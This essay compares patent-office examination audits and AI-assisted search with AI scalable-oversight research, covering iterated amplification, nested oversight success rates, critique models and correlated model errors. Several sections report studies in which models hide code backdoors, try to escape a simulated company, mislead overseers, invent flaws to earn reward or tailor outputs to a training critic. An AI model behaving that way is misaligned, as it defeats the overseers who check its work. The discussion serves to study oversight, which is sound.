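In reply, the USPTO pointed out that a compliant finding means the auditor and a primary examiner agree, while a noncompliant finding means they disagree. It is reasonable to look harder at disagreements, but two people can also agree because neither found the document that defeats the claim. The office accepted the recommendations in both audits, and by June 2025 it was testing a way to recheck compliant findings.

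The USPTO's headline error measures also leave out *double patenting*, which occurs when an owner gets a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. This is a particular risk with continuations. In fiscal 2021 to 2023, the reported error rate for continuing applications was about 17 percent. Counting double patenting would have raised it to about 25 percent. The USPTO says that its annual report links to the double-patenting data.

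### When nobody corrects the error

Supervisors do not always correct the errors that auditors find. The inspector general's office sampled 65 decisions on continuing applications in which auditors had found errors. Supervisors had not corrected 35 percent of them, with a margin of error of about 10 points. In 10 cases, the patent office issued a patent after an auditor had identified a missed rejection. The computer system automatically holds most such patents, but any manager in the technology center can release them. Technology centers said that applicants had resolved some of the errors by amending or canceling claims.

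In 78 percent of the cases, the technology centers also had no evidence that supervisors had coached the examiner. This is a problem for the patent office because coaching is its main justification for leaving errors out of the ratings. One official told GAO that the reviews exist to improve examiners' skills and that charging every possible error can discourage examiners more than it helps them. The USPTO says that supervisors recorded more than 68,000 reviews in fiscal 2023 and regularly coach examiners without documenting it. That may be true, but the office can't show that coaching works without records of who received it.

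The case for coaching is stronger if the quality of examination depends mostly on examiners' own motivation, as Matcham and Schankerman estimate. Bonuses reward only output and timeliness. A former official testified in 2014 that the office had a saying that an examiner "never got fired for doing bad quality work" as long as there was plenty of it. Ten years later, examiners in most of GAO's focus groups expressed much the same view.

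A quality bonus based on eight reviews by the examiner's own supervisor would mostly reward examiners who were lucky or had lenient supervisors. A better first step would be to record every error and decide separately whether to penalize it. Supervisors could then coach without distorting the data. They would need time to do this, though, and Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, reported that the fiscal 2026 appraisal plan gave supervisors more tasks.

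### Building a chain of AI overseers

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has a model answer those, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. The person can repeat the process on a harder question, using the improved model as an assistant.

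*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person who answers questions with help from a model *M*. In the simplest version, each round trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

Suppose the question is whether the self-lighting umbrella is obvious. In the first round, the person asks the model which features each of two documents describes, then works out what the two cover together. The model then learns to make this comparison itself. In the second round, the person asks it to compare many pairs and picks the one closest to the claim. By the third round, the model can find the closest pair, so the person asks for it and decides whether a skilled designer would have combined the two documents. The person delegates the smaller questions but still chooses them and judges how the answers fit together.

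According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the safety argument is that everything the stronger model can do comes from human supervision. This argument depends on errors not building up between rounds. Suppose each question splits into five, the model gets 1 percent of the smallest questions wrong, and any answer that depends on a wrong one is also wrong. Then 5 percent of the combined answers are wrong after one round, 22 percent after two, and 72 percent after three. A person combining the answers will notice some that don't fit, so the real figures should be lower. But the person sees only five answers, which by the third round depend on 125 smaller ones.

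*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, proposed *recursive reward modeling*, which starts with ordinary RLHF on tasks that people can judge unaided. The trained agents then help people judge a harder task, and those judgments train the next reward model and agent. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives traffic planning as an example of a job for a specialized helper.

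In iterated amplification, the person helps produce an answer for the model to copy, whereas in recursive reward modeling, the person judges an answer that the agent produced to win approval. Like any model trained on ratings, the agent therefore has an incentive to look right. The helpers, which also learned from approval, have to be good enough to expose answers that look right but are wrong.

The closest counterpart at the patent office is promotion. Primary examiners check a junior examiner's work until the junior earns signing authority and, as a new primary examiner, can check the work of later recruits. If primary examiners never search foreign journals, the juniors they supervise may not learn to either. As with the AI methods, approving the wrong overseer does more damage than approving one bad piece of work.

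One reason to expect such chains to work is that judging a critique may be easier than answering the original question. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this with people on math problems from China's college entrance exam. They were right 66 percent of the time when they answered the problems, 83 percent when they critiqued answers and 91 percent when they critiqued the critiques. Much of the gain came from the extra work that each layer adds. With comparable effort, majority votes were right 82 percent of the time using answers alone and 87 percent using critiques, so the third layer still improved accuracy by 4 to 9 points.

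### How often nested oversight succeeds

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well a longer chain would work, given that every step has to succeed. They define *nested scalable oversight* as a process in which trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones, which then become the trusted models for the next step.

They treat each step as a game and rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseen system's rating for the game is higher than the overseer's by *g* points, the overseer wins with probability

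1 / (1 + 10^(*g*/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 1 game in 11 when it is rated 400 points lower. A model can have different ratings as overseer and as opponent, because finding a flaw may be easier or harder than hiding one.

In an invented example, the strongest system is 800 points more capable than the first trusted model. Finding flaws is easier than hiding them, which gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. The developer can have the first trusted model oversee the strongest system directly or add models of intermediate capability between them.

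| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Extra steps make each gap smaller, but every added step is another chance to fail, so in this example four steps work better than eight. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage, assuming both ratings rise equally fast with general ability. In this example, oversight would then succeed only 1 percent of the time.

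They measured the ratings by having language models play four games. Overseers had to identify a hidden killer in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot a backdoor in a program or stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company. These are the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer and the developer uses the best number of steps:

| Game | Success rate |
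|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is much higher than the other games' results but hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It is more encouraging that more capable judges did better in debate, while more capable debaters won no more often. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more from added capability than overseers did, mainly because more capable attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

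How bad these rates are depends on how much harm a single failure does. If an overseer has a 10 percent chance of spotting a backdoor and the model keeps inserting new ones, the overseer will probably catch one eventually. But if one escape is enough to lose control, the risk grows with each attempt. Even with only a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the chance of avoiding failure altogether falls to one half after 69 attempts.

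The estimates are rough. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the results for multiple steps by assuming the steps were independent. The models were deceptive because their prompts told them to be, and the measure of general capability came from people's votes on chatbot answers.

### Chains that researchers have run

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a chain of models on chess puzzles, with each student learning from the answers of a smaller model (*weak-to-strong generalization*). The chain ran from a teacher with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which solved 6.9 percent of the puzzles, to a student with 14 billion.

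| What the largest model learned from | Puzzles it solved |
|---|---|
| The smallest model's answers | 38.1% |
| A chain of models | 39.1% |
| The smallest model's answers, filtered | 44.1% |
| A chain of models, filtered at every step | 48.2% |
| The same number of official answers | 40.0% |

The chain alone added only one point. The filter, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activity to predict whether the teacher's answer is right, added six, and the two together added ten. About 95 percent of the smallest model's answers that the filter kept were correct. The filtered chain also beat training on official answers, mainly because the filter selected more useful puzzles, but also because some of the moves it kept were better than the official ones.

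However, the filter had to learn from puzzles with known answers, so it still depended on human input. It also worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The experiment measured skill at chess, and the small models' errors were unintentional, so it provides little evidence about a chain in which one model tries to mislead the next.

AI agents are now helping to design these methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented their work as a way to scale up research on oversight. The agents, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers gave such agents problems where a benchmark can show whether a fix works. The researchers consider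 these problems safer to automate than research that depends on fallible human judgment.

The distinction matters because, as *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns, if an agent proposes a flawed measure of success, all later research that optimizes for it will inherit the flaw. The patent office's error rate is a human example, because every rating that uses the formula has the wrong denominator, however carefully supervisors review.

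### When every layer misses the same flaw

Layers of review are most useful when the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 percent of flaws. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 percent of flaws get past all three. Now suppose that 10 percent of flaws are invisible to everyone and each reviewer misses 11 percent of the rest. Each still misses about 20 percent overall, but about 10 percent of flaws get past all three, and a fourth reviewer would catch almost none of those.

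Patent examiners share blind spots because they use the same search tools and often have similar training. Contractors also sometimes put a patent in the wrong technology category, and GAO notes that future examiners may then have trouble finding it. A supervisor who repeats the search in the category where the patent belongs will miss it too. Challengers search differently, which may be one reason they often find documents the examiner never saw.

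AI models have similar problems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. This is a bad sign for recursive oversight, which relies more on AI judges as people become less able to check them.

Combining judges of different designs may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialized judging models and found that both tended to make errors on the same cases, so using one to back up the other gained little. Some of this overlap may come from the human ratings used as the correct answers, since the raters disagreed on some cases.

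*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations don't necessarily mean that the models share blind spots, because all sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something surprising happens. For example, three forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors.

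Comparing answers can't reveal every shared error either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions in models' answers, which can prove that some are wrong even when no one knows the right answer. But if all the models consistently make the same mistake, their answers won't contradict each other. The patent office's newer approach has a similar limit. Since fiscal 2026, the USPTO has directed extra quality reviews to the areas of examination that deviate most from the norm. That should catch unusually lenient examiners, but not an error that nearly all examiners make.

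### Audits with known answers

In 2021 the Commerce Department's inspector general recommended that the patent office regularly pick applications at random and have two examiners review each one in parallel. This would show how often examiners disagree, but not which one is right or how often both are wrong. The office needs cases with known answers to find that out.

The quality office could start with claims that the appeal board has canceled and the documents it relied on, then send similar claims through every layer of review. Suppose the primary examiner and the auditor each miss 20 of 100 such claims. If their misses are unrelated, about 4 claims should get past both. If 15 get past both, the auditor is mostly repeating the examiner's mistakes, and the office would gain more from an auditor with different training or search tools than from more audits of the same kind.

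An AI developer can do the same with planted flaws and record which layer catches each one. The number of test cases limits what the developer can conclude. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a standard bound for this. If reviewers wrongly accept a share *r* of *n* random test cases, then with 95 percent confidence the true rate is at most

*r* + √(3.0 / 2*n*)

If 5 percent of 150 cases are wrong, the developer can claim a true error rate of at most 15 percent. If 5 percent of 600 cases are wrong, it can claim at most 10 percent. A strict error limit can also exclude most answers. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues set their filter to keep errors below 10 percent, it accepted only 16 percent of the answers.

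The bound applies only to work that resembles the test cases. A developer can collect known answers for problems that people have already solved, but recursive oversight is meant for problems that people can't solve or check unaided. A model that recognizes the test cases could also behave well only on those. The developer can make them harder to recognize by drawing them from ordinary work and checking them afterward at much greater length. The patent office could do this by spending 100 hours on each of a few of its 12,000 audits.

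## AI tools for the reviewer, in patent offices and in AI oversight

Adding reviewers does little about a flaw they all miss, so patent offices and AI developers have also tried to give each reviewer better tools. Search tools return documents that the reviewer still has to read and judge, while drafting tools return a conclusion with reasons. US patent examiners have had AI search since 2021, and the USPTO is now developing drafting tools.

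### What examiners have now

In *Statement of John A. Squires*, Squires (2026) told Congress when the patent office introduced its AI tools. In 2021 the office introduced an automatic system for classifying applications by technology, and later that year a search feature called More Like This Document. It added Similarity Search in 2022. Examiners have had to use AI search on every application since July 2025, and the office gave them three enhanced versions of Similarity Search in February 2026.

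*Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (Snell & Wilmer, 2026) reports that in April 2026 examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination, although some supervisors had been trying out an approved tool since the previous summer. Will (2026) reports in *USPTO has over 20 AI capabilities with more coming, CIO says* that by September a plugin had summarized more than 100,000 applications for examiners, and the USPTO was considering tools to draft office actions.

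In October, Acting Commissioner for Patents Barry Schindler said giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The average application took 27.9 months in February. An agent carries out several steps of a task by itself, and the drafting tools the office described in April give some idea of what those steps might be.

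| Tool | What it takes in | What it returns | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Like This Document | A document the examiner picks | Similar documents | Examiner |
| Similarity Search | The application | Similar US and foreign patent documents | Examiner |
| ASAP! pilot | A newly filed application | Up to ten ranked documents, sent to the applicant | Applicant decides whether to amend; examiner may ignore the list |
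| Summary plugin | The application | A summary | Examiner |
| Planned drafting tools | The application and prior art | Draft readings of the claims, matching passages and reasons for obviousness | Examiner edits the draft and remains its author |

USPTO slides describe a tool that would build a complete office action from an examiner's notes, including a brief description of the relevant prior art.

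Drafting tools could change which errors examiners make. A tool that drafts the argument for combining the push-button umbrella with the camping lantern would remove much of the extra work that makes a rejection slower than an allowance. It might therefore reduce false grants even if it found no new documents. But it could also produce a plausible argument for combining almost any two documents, and an examiner in a hurry might send it out without thinking it through. The applicant would then have to pay an attorney to answer the rejection.

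### What the usage figures leave out

By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million searches with the AI features. According to Washington Technology's *USPTO touts success in AI applications* (2025), they used one AI tool almost 850,000 times between March 2024 and February 2025. That is about 95 uses per examiner, or between one and two per new application.

These numbers show that examiners use the tools, but they don't measure what examiners find with them. GAO concluded in 2025 that the office had never assessed whether AI search led examiners to more appropriate prior art. Now that AI search is mandatory, usage is an even weaker measure of its usefulness, because examiners have to run the search whether or not it helps.

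In surveys from fiscal 2023, examiners said that the available AI tools prolonged examination and were not yet useful. In a 2024 survey, 46 percent were dissatisfied with their prior art search tools in general, and some told GAO that the system crashed regularly. They also called the automated classification system a "severe burden." Correcting a wrong classification takes so long that many examiners just examine the unfamiliar application instead.

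An AI tool that takes up some of an examiner's time can still be worthwhile if it finds enough flaws that the examiner would miss. Suppose an examiner has 8 hours to search and would miss 10 percent of flaws, and reading the tool's results takes one of those hours. With 7 hours left, the simple search model gives a miss rate of 13 percent. The tool then has to catch a quarter of the flaws that the examiner's shorter search misses to bring the rate back to 10 percent.

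The complaints predate the newest tools, which may be better. Squires told Congress that AI had increased how often examiners put foreign prior art on the record. This is encouraging because hurried examiners may neglect foreign documents. But an examiner can cite a document without using it to reject anything, so the office would need to show that the additional documents changed decisions.

### The ASAP! pilot

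The Artificial Intelligence Search Automated Pilot, or ASAP!, which began in October 2025, sends search results to the applicant before an examiner starts work. Michael Borella explains on the Patent Docs blog that the applicant petitions to join on the day of filing and later receives a notice listing up to ten documents, ranked by relevance. The applicant can ignore the notice, amend the claims, ask to postpone examination, or abandon the application and recover the search fee.

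For an honest applicant, this could save a round of examination. The umbrella's inventor would learn about the push-button umbrella long before the first office action and could add the light sensor right away. In early 2026, the first office action came after an average of 22 months. The examiner would then spend the first and longest search on the claim the inventor wants.

The office first wanted about 1,600 applications for the program, but by mid-April 2026 it had received only 169 petitions and granted 76. It doubled its target to 3,200, extended the deadline to June 1 and waived the $450 fee. In the extension notice (USPTO (2026)), the office said it needed more information to evaluate the program. The notice contained no findings, and the office does not appear to have published any since.

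Accounts differ on which parts of an application the tool uses in its search. Borella relays a report that Squires announced at a conference a second version that would search the claims, which implies that the first version used only the description. But when the pilot launched, Munck and Kasparek wrote that the search used the description, claims, abstract and classification.

The difference could change what the tool finds. If the umbrella's description has three pages on a folding mechanism and one sentence on the light sensor, a search based on the description might return ten folding umbrellas. A search based on the claims would be more likely to return documents about sensors. Searching from the description is still useful because the applicant may later claim other features in it, but a list of ten documents has little room for both kinds of result.

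The pilot's stated aim is to "evaluate the impact of sharing the results of an automated search," according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Pushes for More ASAP! Search Pilot Participants with Extended Deadline* (2026). Measuring that impact is different from measuring the quality of the search. The impact will be hard to measure using volunteers, because applicants who ask for an early search may already be more careful than others. The office could address this by running the search on every willing applicant's claims but sending the results to a random half of those applicants.

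### Finding documents and judging them

*PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on parts of the examiner's job. It assembled 8,143 US examination records, including the applications, the documents cited against them and the examiners' reasons. The models had to pick out the relevant prior art, find the passages that mattered, and decide whether the claim was new and non-obvious. They were fairly good at the first two steps but struggled with the third.

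In *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, Ikoma and Mitamura (2025) gave models a claim and a cited document from real cases and asked only about novelty. Generative models reached what the paper calls a reasonable level of accuracy, and their explanations were good enough to show how the claim and the document were related. This is consistent with the result on obviousness, which requires more judgment than novelty does.

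Models have improved a great deal since both papers, so the reported scores are probably out of date. But both benchmarks still treat the examiner's decision as correct, even though hurried examiners grant some claims that they should reject. A model that agreed with every past decision, including the mistaken ones, would get a perfect score. A better test would include claims that the appeal board later canceled, because a good model should disagree with the examiner's decision to grant them.

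The benchmarks also use applications as originally written, but an applicant who knows how the tool works can write theirs differently.

### Wording that hides prior art

Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020), in *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, studied what happens when an application leaves out information that a search tool needs. Applicants can do this deliberately. If the umbrella's inventor calls it a "portable overhead shelter with integral luminaire," a tool that matches language may return market stalls and street lamps.

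In one experiment, graduate students acted as patent examiners. They searched for prior art with either a machine-learning tool or an older keyword-based one, chosen at random, and some also received advice from an expert in the field. The machine-learning tool tended to find documents worded like the claim, and the students needed expert knowledge to find the most relevant prior art from there. For example, an expert knows that a "luminaire" is a lamp and that people also call an overhead shelter a parasol. Skill with the newer kind of software also mattered, so an experienced examiner may not benefit from a new tool immediately.

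The participants weren't professional examiners, and the tool was much cruder than a current language model, which would handle "luminaire" easily. But a modern applicant can also use a language model to find twenty ways to describe an umbrella. The finding that the tool did not replace knowledge of the field still applies. The USPTO has cut technical training while expanding AI search, and an office that responds to better search this way may be losing the knowledge that makes the search useful.

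The patent office could test for this weakness with little work. It could take claims for which it already knows the best prior art, reword each in several ways that keep the legal meaning, and run the search again. If rewording drops the known document out of the top ten results, applicants can hide prior art the same way.

### Training a model to find faults

In AI oversight, the closest equivalent of an examiner's search tool is a *critique model*, which reads another model's output and describes what is wrong with it. A person reads the output and the critique before deciding whether to accept the output.

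Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to critique short summaries by imitating critiques that people had written. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who didn't. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. The study found signs that models often had information about an answer's flaws that they left out of their critiques. Examiners who suspect that a claim is obvious but can't build a rejection are in a similar position.

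McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the method to computer programs and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning:

1. Contractors take a program written by a model, insert a subtle bug and describe it.
2. The critique model writes several critiques of the altered program.
3. People compare the critiques, taking into account whether each one catches the bug and whether it invents others.
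4. The developer uses those comparisons to train the critique model by RLHF.

Patent benchmarks rely on a reviewer's verdict for the right answer, but when a bug has been inserted, the researchers already know the right answer. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented more. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer. However, these comparisons only covered the critiques, and a better critique doesn't guarantee that its reader makes a better final decision.

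It can be hard to train an AI critic not to invent problems. If a developer rewards the critic only for giving proofs the right score, the critic can earn the reward by giving a bad proof a low score and making up the reasons. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) added a second model that checks whether the problems the critic describes exist. The second model's average quality score for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic scored proofs as accurately as before. The improvement is partly circular, because the second model also provided the training signal.

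### How many false alarms are worth it

When bad work is rare, most of a critic's warnings can be false alarms, even if it usually passes good work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and a reviewer needs 10 minutes to check each warning.

| Critic | Flawed outputs caught | Good outputs flagged | Warnings that are right | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 40 | 95 | 30% | 22.5 hours |
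| Cautious | 30 | 10 | 75% | 6.7 hours |

The sensitive critic catches ten more flaws, each taking about 95 minutes. That time is worthwhile if one flaw could cause a serious accident, but not if most are spelling mistakes. Reviewers who find that 70 percent of warnings are false may also stop reading them carefully.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes an AI code reviewer that OpenAI's own engineers use. The company accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Engineers changed their code in response to slightly more than half of its comments. This is one of the few measurements from everyday work of a critic's effect on what people do, although an engineer may also change the code just to get rid of a comment.

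The same choice would be riskier at the patent office, where an application is granted by default if the examiner misses a flaw. The resulting patent can last for 20 years, whereas a software company can fix a missed bug the following week.

### Saved hours and higher quotas

A tool that saves time improves the review only if the reviewer keeps some of that time. Suppose an examiner has 20 hours, spends 8 of them searching, and misses 10 percent of flaws. A drafting tool cuts the remaining work from 12 hours to 8. The effect on the miss rate depends on how the office adjusts the quota.

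| Hours allowed per application | Hours left for searching | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (examiner keeps the saved time) | 12 | 3% |
| 16 (office takes all of it) | 8 | 10% |
| 14 (office overestimates the saving) | 6 | 18% |

In the last row, a useful tool has made examination worse. Managers could easily cause this result if they base the new quota on a demonstration with simple applications or on the fastest examiners.

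USPTO officials have described both uses of the time saved. One told Washington Technology that AI tools free examiners for "more thoughtful" work, while Schindler's October comment was about shortening the review. Schindler also linked the shorter process to examiners having time to phone applicants, which might well prevent misunderstandings, but examiners can't spend that time searching.

So far the evidence that AI search leads to higher quotas for examiners is only circumstantial. The USPTO tightened its production rules three months after it made AI search mandatory, but it had a record backlog and might have raised the quota anyway.

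AI developers face the same choice whenever a critic halves the time a rater needs. If they have the rater review twice as many outputs, they should measure the error rate again, because a test with generous review times is weak evidence of how well a rater does in half the time.

### When reviewers defer to the tool

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to lose when the AI was better. Those losses are worrying for AI oversight, where the tool may soon be much better at the task than the person who has the final say.

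One reason is that people follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Expertise helped, as it did in the patent search experiment, but it did not stop experts from following wrong suggestions.

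What an AI tool shows reviewers seems to affect how appropriately they trust it. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people checking facts in AI outputs. An AI assistant improved their accuracy, but showing them its verdict, confidence and explanation led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

This gives some reason for caution about the patent office's move from using AI for search to using it for drafting. Finding a document may take hours, but an examiner can check in a minute whether it shows a lamp in a handle. A drafted argument for obviousness already includes a judgment. The office plans to make every AI suggestion traceable to specific sources, so an examiner will be able to check each one, but a hurried examiner may not.

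The more common danger may be that the tool finds nothing and the reviewer then spends less time checking. Suppose a critic catches 80 of 100 flaws and a reviewer catches 70 percent of the rest, the same share as when working alone, which leaves 6. If the reviewer spends half as long on outputs that the critic passes, the reviewer's miss rate rises from 30 to 55 percent under the search model, and 11 flaws get through. If the reviewer stops checking those outputs, 20 get through. That is still fewer than the 30 the reviewer would miss without the critic, so the tool would look like a success if judged by the average error rate. Only a separate count for the outputs that the critic passed would show that the reviewer had stopped checking them.

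### Similar models, similar blind spots

The reviewer's tool may also share weaknesses with the system that produced the work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of this. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

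(agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64 percent of the questions and will choose the same wrong option on another 1.3 percent, so they will agree by chance on about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 85 percent, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The paper's version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option instead of just its final choice.

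Goel and colleagues then had models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. A developer who uses one model to grade a similar one may therefore get an inflated score without anyone intending it.

A critic model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they differed in both.

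In patent examination, the risk is that applicants and examiners will come to use similar models, which tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a batch of claims has 100 flaws, and the applicant fixes the 80 that a drafting tool catches. The examiner's tool would normally catch 80 percent of flaws too. If the two tools' misses are unrelated, the examiner's tool catches 16 of the remaining 20 and 4 get through. If the tools are similar enough that the examiner's tool misses three-quarters of those 20, 15 get through.

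Fifteen is still fewer than the 20 that would get through if the applicant used no tool, so honest screening helps even when the two tools share blind spots. But because of those blind spots, a test on unscreened claims will overstate how well the examiner's tool works in practice. The outcome is much worse if the applicant uses the drafting tool to reword the claims until it no longer flags the flaws. If the examiner's tool is identical, it would then miss all 100.

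The same thing can happen without a dishonest applicant if a developer uses a critic's approval to train a model. The developer can detect this by keeping a second critic out of training and using it only for audits. If the training critic flags 90 percent fewer problems and the audit critic only 20 percent fewer, much of the apparent improvement probably comes from the model fitting its work to the training critic. This works only if the audit critic is different enough from the training critic, which the two papers suggest is hard to arrange with language models alone. Running the program or measuring a physical result can catch errors that reading alone would miss.

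### What a fair trial would measure

The patent office has said it will not expand its drafting tools without clear evidence of better quality. Snell & Wilmer list the planned measures, which include time saved on routine work, the clarity of first office actions, examiner satisfaction, and changes in after-final filings and requests for continued examination. None of these counts wrong decisions. Requests for continued examination, for example, would fall whether examiners wrote better first actions or granted more bad claims.

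A fair trial needs a mix of applications with known flaws and applications whose claims are known to be good. The office would assign each application at random to an examiner with no AI tool, one who sees only the documents the tool finds, or one who also sees a conclusion drafted by the tool. Examiners in all three groups should have the same hours. A fourth group could have the drafting tool and fewer hours, to show what happens if the office raises quotas because the tool saves time.

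For each group, the office should report false grants, false rejections and time spent, with separate results for cases in which the tool was right, was wrong or returned nothing. In some cases, examiners should record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output, so that the office can count how often the tool led them to correct a wrong decision and how often it led them to abandon a right one. An AI developer can run the same trial with planted flaws, and should include outputs both from models closely related to the critic and from unrelated models.

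The trial has to be larger than ASAP! was in April. It needs about 290 flawed applications in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 20 percent in the share of flaws missed. With 76 applications in each group, the office could reliably detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more, even if all 76 contained a flaw.

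## What checking is worth, and where patents and AI differ

A fair trial could show how many errors an extra hour or a better tool prevents, but someone still has to decide whether preventing them is worth the money. In patent law, that argument goes back to *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001), which concluded that the office is right not to examine applications very closely.

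### The case for letting bad patents through

Lemley's argument has four premises:

1. Few patents ever matter. At most 2 percent end up in a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2 percent reach a trial. Lemley guessed that owners sue over or collect royalties on about 5 percent. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees.
2. A bad patent does little harm until its owner asserts it against someone. Companies also get patents to impress investors or to deter rivals from suing, and a weak patent may do for that.
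3. Closer examination costs money on every application, including those that nobody will ever hear about again.
4. Courts look much harder. An examiner then had 18 hours per application, while the lawyers and experts in a lawsuit spend hundreds or thousands of hours on validity.

It follows that society should put up with some bad patents and examine closely the few that people fight over.

In Lemley's hypothetical, doubling the examiner's 18 hours would raise the cost of a typical new application from $20,000 to $30,000, mostly in lawyers' and office fees, and reduce both applications and patents by 10 percent. The extra cost would total $1.52 billion a year. Companies spent $2.62 billion a year on patent lawsuits and licensing, so 10 percent fewer patents would save only $262 million a year.

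The 10 percent was a guess, so Lemley also tried 46 percent, the share of patents that courts found invalid when they ruled on validity. The saving rose to $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. Lemley also considered owners of bad patents who demand payments just small enough that nobody goes to court. He estimated that at most $443 million a year of those payments was avoidable.

Farrell and Merges doubted that the courts would catch bad patents, pointing to a "grave imbalance of incentives" between patent owners and challengers in a passage quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). Ghosh and Kesan objected that Lemley had counted the system's costs without properly considering its benefits, according to Patently-O (2004).

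### Replacing the guesses with estimates

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, repeated the calculation with data on 3.9 million applications. They used the promotion evidence to estimate the effect of doubling every examiner's time.

| | Lemley's assumptions | Frakes and Wasserman's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
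| Annual cost | $1,520 million, including applicants' lawyers | $660 million, office staff only |
| Annual savings | $262 million | $904 million |

Giving examiners more time reduces lawsuits by a larger proportion than it reduces patents, because the patents it prevents are more likely than others to be litigated. Applications that went to GS-14 examiners later led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as those that went to GS-7 examiners, who have about twice as much time. Lemley had assumed that the patents a stricter office would refuse were no more likely than others to end up in court.

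If we replace the 10 percent in Lemley's calculation with 27 percent, the savings on lawsuits and licensing rise to about $710 million, and the avoidable payments to owners of bad patents rise to $1.2 billion. Together they exceed the $1.52 billion cost. But Lemley gave the payments as an upper limit, and most of that money moves from one company to another, so counting all of it as a loss to society biases the comparison toward the reform.

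Frakes and Wasserman's result is also less secure than it appears from the totals. They estimate that the reform would save $491 million on lawsuits and $112 million on challenges at the appeal board. Together, these savings are $603 million, which is less than the reform would cost. It pays for itself only if they also count $301 million that applicants would save on lawyers because examiners with more time issue fewer office actions. They had already halved that figure because of doubts about the method, and in one comparison in their presentation of the paper, they even say that they "conservatively assume zero".

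A review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell also questions whether more time would lead to fewer office actions and whether the office could hire enough good examiners. The extra 7.7 million hours would take about 4,800 people, if each spends 1,600 hours a year examining. The review still calls the estimates the most evidence-based so far, and suggests adding time gradually and testing the results.

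### Are bad patents a serious problem?

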